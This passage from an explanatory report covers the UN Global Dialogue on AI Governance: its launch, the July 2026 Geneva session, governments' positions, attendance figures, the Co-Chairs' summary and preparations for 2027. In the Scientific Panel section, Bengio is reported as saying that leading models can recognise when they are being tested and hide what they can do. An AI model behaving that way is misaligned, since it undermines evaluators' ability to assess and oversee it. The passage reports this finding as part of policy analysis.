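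Critics also worry about overlap. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide in November 2025, and Mishra and Manger warn of fragmentation if the Dialogue develops separately from the G7, the G20, regional bodies and the AI summits. The organisers respond that the Dialogue should connect existing initiatives, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. This is plausible because membership is universal, which is the part of Recommendation 2 that the resolution preserved best. The 118 countries in the Advisory Body's count now have a place to speak, even if they have little influence over the companies that build AI.

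The link to scientific evidence is useful for similar reasons, because a government with no AI researchers gets the same annual assessment as one with hundreds. But according to Tanner and colleagues, the Panel's co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations in its first report because they thought this would politicise the evidence. That may protect the Panel's credibility, but governments have to decide how to respond to the evidence, and they have two days a year at the Dialogue to discuss it.

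### The losses that matter most

Dropping the split between opportunities and risks did little harm, since one meeting can cover both. Losing the second meeting matters more, because a gap of a year or more makes it harder for rival governments to build the working relationships that the Advisory Body hoped for. AEI and Chatham House both doubt that international bodies of this kind could respond well to an unexpected AI crisis. A second meeting would not have solved that problem, since even six months is far too long to wait in an emergency, but it would have let governments share what they had learned from an event while it was still recent.

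For interoperability, the weaker secretariat and the missing repository probably matter more than the number of meetings. For officials to make their rules compatible, someone has to collect the laws, compare the definitions and keep the comparison up to date, and small governments are the least able to do this themselves. Existing UN staff could do this work without a new resolution, but they would need time and money.

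Dropping incident sharing is the most serious omission, because it was one of the Advisory Body's four purposes and other authorities are already setting rules for reporting incidents. The forum that Tanner and colleagues describe discussed California's reporting law, which covers four categories of risk, and efforts by California and New York to coordinate their definitions of an AI incident. It also discussed wider use of the OECD's system for classifying incidents. These steps are sensible, but most of the 118 countries have no say in them, and incompatible definitions would make it harder to tell whether the same system had failed in several places.

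Some participants want to bring incident reporting back. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which five civil society coalitions wrote after the Geneva session, calls for common approaches to it. Costa Rica, whose ambassador helped lead the negotiations on the resolution, proposed in Geneva that countries work on compatible incident reporting before the 2027 Dialogue, according to a UN transcript. The 2027 Co-Chairs could put incident reporting on the agenda without a change to the resolution.

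## What has the Global Dialogue done since its launch?

The Global Dialogue has had a launch meeting and one working session. The President of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, chaired the launch in New York on 25 September 2025. The launch was an informal meeting with no power to make decisions. Guterres said there that the Dialogue would give governments, industry and civil society a space to "advance common solutions together", according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*.

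The day before, in a Security Council debate on AI, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had rejected attempts by international bodies to put AI under centralised control and global governance. Consistent with that position, the United States voted against the Scientific Panel's members in February 2026. The result, 117 to 2, shows how isolated the United States was. It is weaker evidence of enthusiasm among other governments, because approving a list of experts commits them to very little and 74 member states abstained or did not vote.

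China supported the UN process and also proposed its own institution, a World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang suggested it two months before the launch, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies later that year, as Tanner and colleagues recount.

### Preparing for Geneva

Baerbock appointed the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, as Co-Chairs. Aneja and Gupta see the choice of two smaller countries as an effort to shift influence away from the Western nations that had dominated earlier forums. But Estonia belongs to the EU and NATO, so the choice did more to include small states than non-Western ones.

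The Co-Chairs held six months of consultations starting in January 2026 and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Developing countries make up about two-thirds of the UN's membership, so a ranking by governments tends to reflect developing countries' priorities.

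The UN set four themes for the Dialogue: AI's opportunities and wider implications; AI divides, including access to open-source models; safe and trustworthy AI; and human rights, including transparency and human oversight. In May the Co-Chairs invited governments and other stakeholders to apply to co-chair the thematic discussions, as Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports.

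Outside groups wanted different things from the session. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked for a targeted agenda grounded in international law, genuine participation by all stakeholders, and better coordination between existing initiatives. Camelli and de Mooij wanted work to begin on their roadmap. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called for financing and measurable progress on existing commitments (*First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026). The Co-Chairs could act on the coalition's requests in how they ran the meeting, but they had no budget to distribute.

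### The Scientific Panel's report

The session opened on 6 July 2026 with speeches by UN leaders, followed by the Scientific Panel's preliminary report. The Panel's members had written the report in about six weeks. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist. Ressa described the findings as the minimum that all the members agreed on.

Bengio told delegates that there is still no technical guarantee that AI systems will follow human instructions or laws, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the day. He also said tests had shown that leading models can recognise when they are being tested and hide what they can do. Ressa gave examples of harm to particular people, including a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous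 insecticides".

The speaker for the Panel's working group on governance said that researchers can hardly measure the real effect of governance in companies or countries. Governments had come to Geneva to share best practices, but they have little evidence about which ones work. The Panel plans a separate brief on this question before the 2027 session.

The report made no policy recommendations, but some members went further on stage. The speaker for the security working group called for rapid, coordinated international standards. Bengio, giving a personal opinion, called the current path "seriously dangerous".

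Governments tended to cite the findings that supported their positions. The Group of 77 said the report confirmed what developing countries had been saying about the concentration of computing power and expertise. Spain's minister stressed the speed of AI development and used the report to argue for independent evaluation of AI systems, while the American speaker did not mention the report.

### What governments said

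Most countries had three minutes to speak, and the organisers switched off microphones when time ran out. Several speeches, including the American one, end mid-sentence in the transcripts. Ministers mostly described their national AI strategies, but the main groups and powers also set out what they wanted from international cooperation.

| Speaker | Main priorities | Role for the UN |
|---|---|---|
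| Group of 77 and China | Skills, infrastructure and voluntary financing for developing countries | Connect discussion with implementation |
| Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building | Equal rights to develop AI; no unilateral economic measures that breach international law | Coordinate development cooperation; promote sharing of safety tools |
| China | Open-source AI and support for the global South | Primary channel for AI governance |
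| European Union | Risk-based rules grounded in human rights | Clarify risks and develop ideas for solutions |
| United States | Wider use of AI; voluntary cooperation between government and companies | None mentioned |

Katie Strickland, an adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States on the second day. She called voluntary cooperation with industry the only approach to AI security agile enough to meet new challenges, according to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. She also presented exports of American AI as an opportunity for "bilateral diplomacy". Her speech was milder than the American statement in February because she did not attack the Dialogue, but she gave the UN no role.

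Both rich and poor countries supported binding rules. Luxembourg's prime minister wanted binding international rules wherever voluntary principles fall short, and Eswatini's prime minister wanted enforceable national and international frameworks. Bahrain said it was leading exploratory work towards a study of a global AI treaty. Indonesia's minister, by contrast, summed up the country's position as "capacity before compliance".

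Governments agreed more on interoperability. Costa Rica, Indonesia and Kenya each said that it should not mean identical laws, and Kenya described it as a common baseline for safety. Chile proposed a network of test environments under common rules, and Zimbabwe wanted countries to recognise each other's AI ethics standards. Cambodia suggested cooperation on monitoring AI incidents, a purpose that the Advisory Body had proposed but that was later dropped. The Co-Chairs' summary could include these ideas, but the session had no procedure for adopting them.

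Some speakers raised military AI even though the Dialogue excludes it. Guterres acknowledged that the Dialogue was about civilian AI, then called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Luxembourg and Iraq also raised military uses.

### How many people attended?

*The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts attendance at over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, which covers the summary released in September, gives a lower figure of more than 3,000, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations.

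The higher figure probably includes people who registered but did not come. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said at the opening ceremony that more than 4,000 people "have registered". The UN also now cites 163 countries, which suggests that the later numbers better reflect who took part.

That means at least 30 of the UN's 193 member states sent no delegation, although Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 sat at the same table. Attendance was still much broader than at earlier AI meetings. Even if all 30 absent states were among the 118 that had belonged to none of the seven initiatives the Advisory Body looked at, 88 of the 118 would have attended.

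### Did governments adopt anything?

Guterres used the opening speech to call for an AI Child Safety Pledge with three rules for any system that children can reach:

1. Companies should test it specifically for child safety, with independent oversight, before they deploy it.
2. They should prevent it from generating sexual images of children, and should detect, report and remove such images.
3. The system should stop when a child shows signs of distress and connect the child to human support.

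The pledge was a proposal that governments had not agreed to. Later that day, a reporter asked the Co-Chairs whether it was ready for endorsement and whether they expected a joint statement. López named the Co-Chairs' summary as the main outcome and did not say that anyone could yet sign the pledge, according to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Neither the UN's page on the session nor ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* records the pledge's adoption.

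In their summary, the Co-Chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit, so closing them requires sustained investment and cooperation.
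3. Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life cycle.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a "distinctive convening platform" for cooperation.

Few governments would object to most of this. The second point doesn't specify an amount of money or a donor. The fourth makes the UN a convening platform, which is only a place to meet and so a smaller role than China's "primary channel". The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Co-Chairs' acknowledgment that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

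The session produced some practical tools. The Co-Chairs set up a partnerships hub where governments and organisations can list existing projects and look for partners. UN agencies launched an expanded version of their AI Resource Hub, which includes training and fellowships. Their data showed 623 capacity-building initiatives across the UN, only 87 of which involved more than one agency. The Resource Hub may help officials find training and avoid duplication, but it does not replace the repository the Advisory Body proposed, because it covers the UN's own work and not national AI laws.

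Guterres promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. Baerbock told reporters that the fund would be set up before the 2027 session but could not say how much money it would have.

### Was there really agreement on human rights?

In *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the international lawyers Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns report that the written statements of the Group of 77, the Group of Friends, Türkiye and Japan contain no reference to human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. They conclude that a global approach based on human rights divides countries, and that universal access to AI is a more promising subject for commitments.

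The lawyers have identified a real difference in emphasis, but leaving human rights out of a statement does not mean opposing them. A group statement contains what all its members will accept, and individual members often went further. Among the Group of 77's members, Qatar called respect for human rights "a fundamental principle", and India, Indonesia and Botswana also endorsed human rights in their own speeches. Uruguay appears on both sides of the lawyers' comparison because its representative delivered the Group of 77's statement. Japan's omission is also hard to read as hostility to human rights.

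Still, the lawyers' finding is a reason for caution about the Co-Chairs' third area of convergence, because López and Tammsaar didn't need governments to approve its wording. If the Group of 77 leaves human rights out of its common position again in 2027, the new Co-Chairs will find it harder to get strong language on rights into a text that governments have to agree on.

### The United States and China

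Tanner and colleagues link the Geneva session to a widening divide between the two leading AI powers. China sent its minister of industry and information technology, while the United States took part only "at the working level".

The United States and China were also building their own coalitions. In late June, ten more partners joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals, bringing it to 24 signatories. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

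Countries can join these coalitions and still cooperate at the UN. El Salvador joined Pax Silica shortly before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue, and its vice president spoke about both in Geneva. China's minister told the session that China supports the UN's central role, then invited delegates to Shanghai.

The divide matters more for the Advisory Body's hope that regular meetings would build working relationships between rivals. The Chinese and American speakers appeared a day apart, and neither responded to the other. Diplomats may have talked privately, but a series of three-minute statements does little to encourage such talks.

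Officials and experts who discussed the session at a forum on 23 July gave it mixed reviews, according to Tanner and colleagues. Several were optimistic, and more than one called it the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to shape the direction of AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and saw no clear next steps. Both views fit the transcripts. Many governments that had been absent from earlier initiatives spoke, but they had little time to examine each other's proposals.

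### Access for civil society

The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), a read-out report by five civil society coalitions, praises the Co-Chairs for bringing different stakeholders into the process. It also reports that participants at a meeting held straight after the session were more critical. They wanted to know how the organisers had shaped the agenda and used written submissions, and asked for more than symbolic inclusion.

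The timetable partly supports both views. On the first morning, the UN allotted two hours to governments and one hour to the plenary with other stakeholders. In that plenary, participants on the floor spoke before the invited panel. In the afternoon, the discussions on AI's opportunities and on AI divides ran at the same time, so an organisation that could afford to send only one person had to choose between them.

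Location was another barrier. ITU reported that Linda Bonyo, who runs a digital law organisation in Nairobi, complained that AI governance discussions are concentrated in Geneva. The Dialogue's move to New York in 2027 will help organisations based there, but New York is no easier to reach from Nairobi than Geneva is. Gill had told the opening ceremony that inclusion was not "a one-shot" and that the UN would keep working on it.

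### Preparing for New York

According to the UN, the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea on 16 October 2026 as Co-Chairs of the second session, to be held in May 2027. Gill's office will take over coordinating the secretariat from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO.

Williams and Cha have a harder task than their predecessors. They must lead the consultations on common understandings as well as organise the meeting. They had 199 days between their appointment and the session, while Tammsaar said the first Co-Chairs had spent 248 days preparing. In mid-November, the Center on International Cooperation described them as still shaping a roadmap. The talks could continue after the May session if necessary, because the high-level review comes four months later.

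Child protection is probably the easiest place to start. Tammsaar said governments could put political differences aside on the subject. The G7 had adopted a declaration on children's online safety in June, and Strickland listed protecting children among the aims of American AI policy. Capacity-building has the broadest support among developing countries, but an agreement on it would raise the question of who pays.

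The UN will also change leaders when Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg et al., 2026) calls the choice of his successor critical for the UN's work on AI. A new Secretary-General could give the Dialogue less staff and attention, although only the General Assembly can change its mandate.

The United States voted against the Scientific Panel's members but still attended the Geneva meeting, where it could give a speech without agreeing to anything. In the consultations for 2027, governments will be asked to agree on priorities for international AI governance, which is much closer to what Kratsios rejected in 2025.
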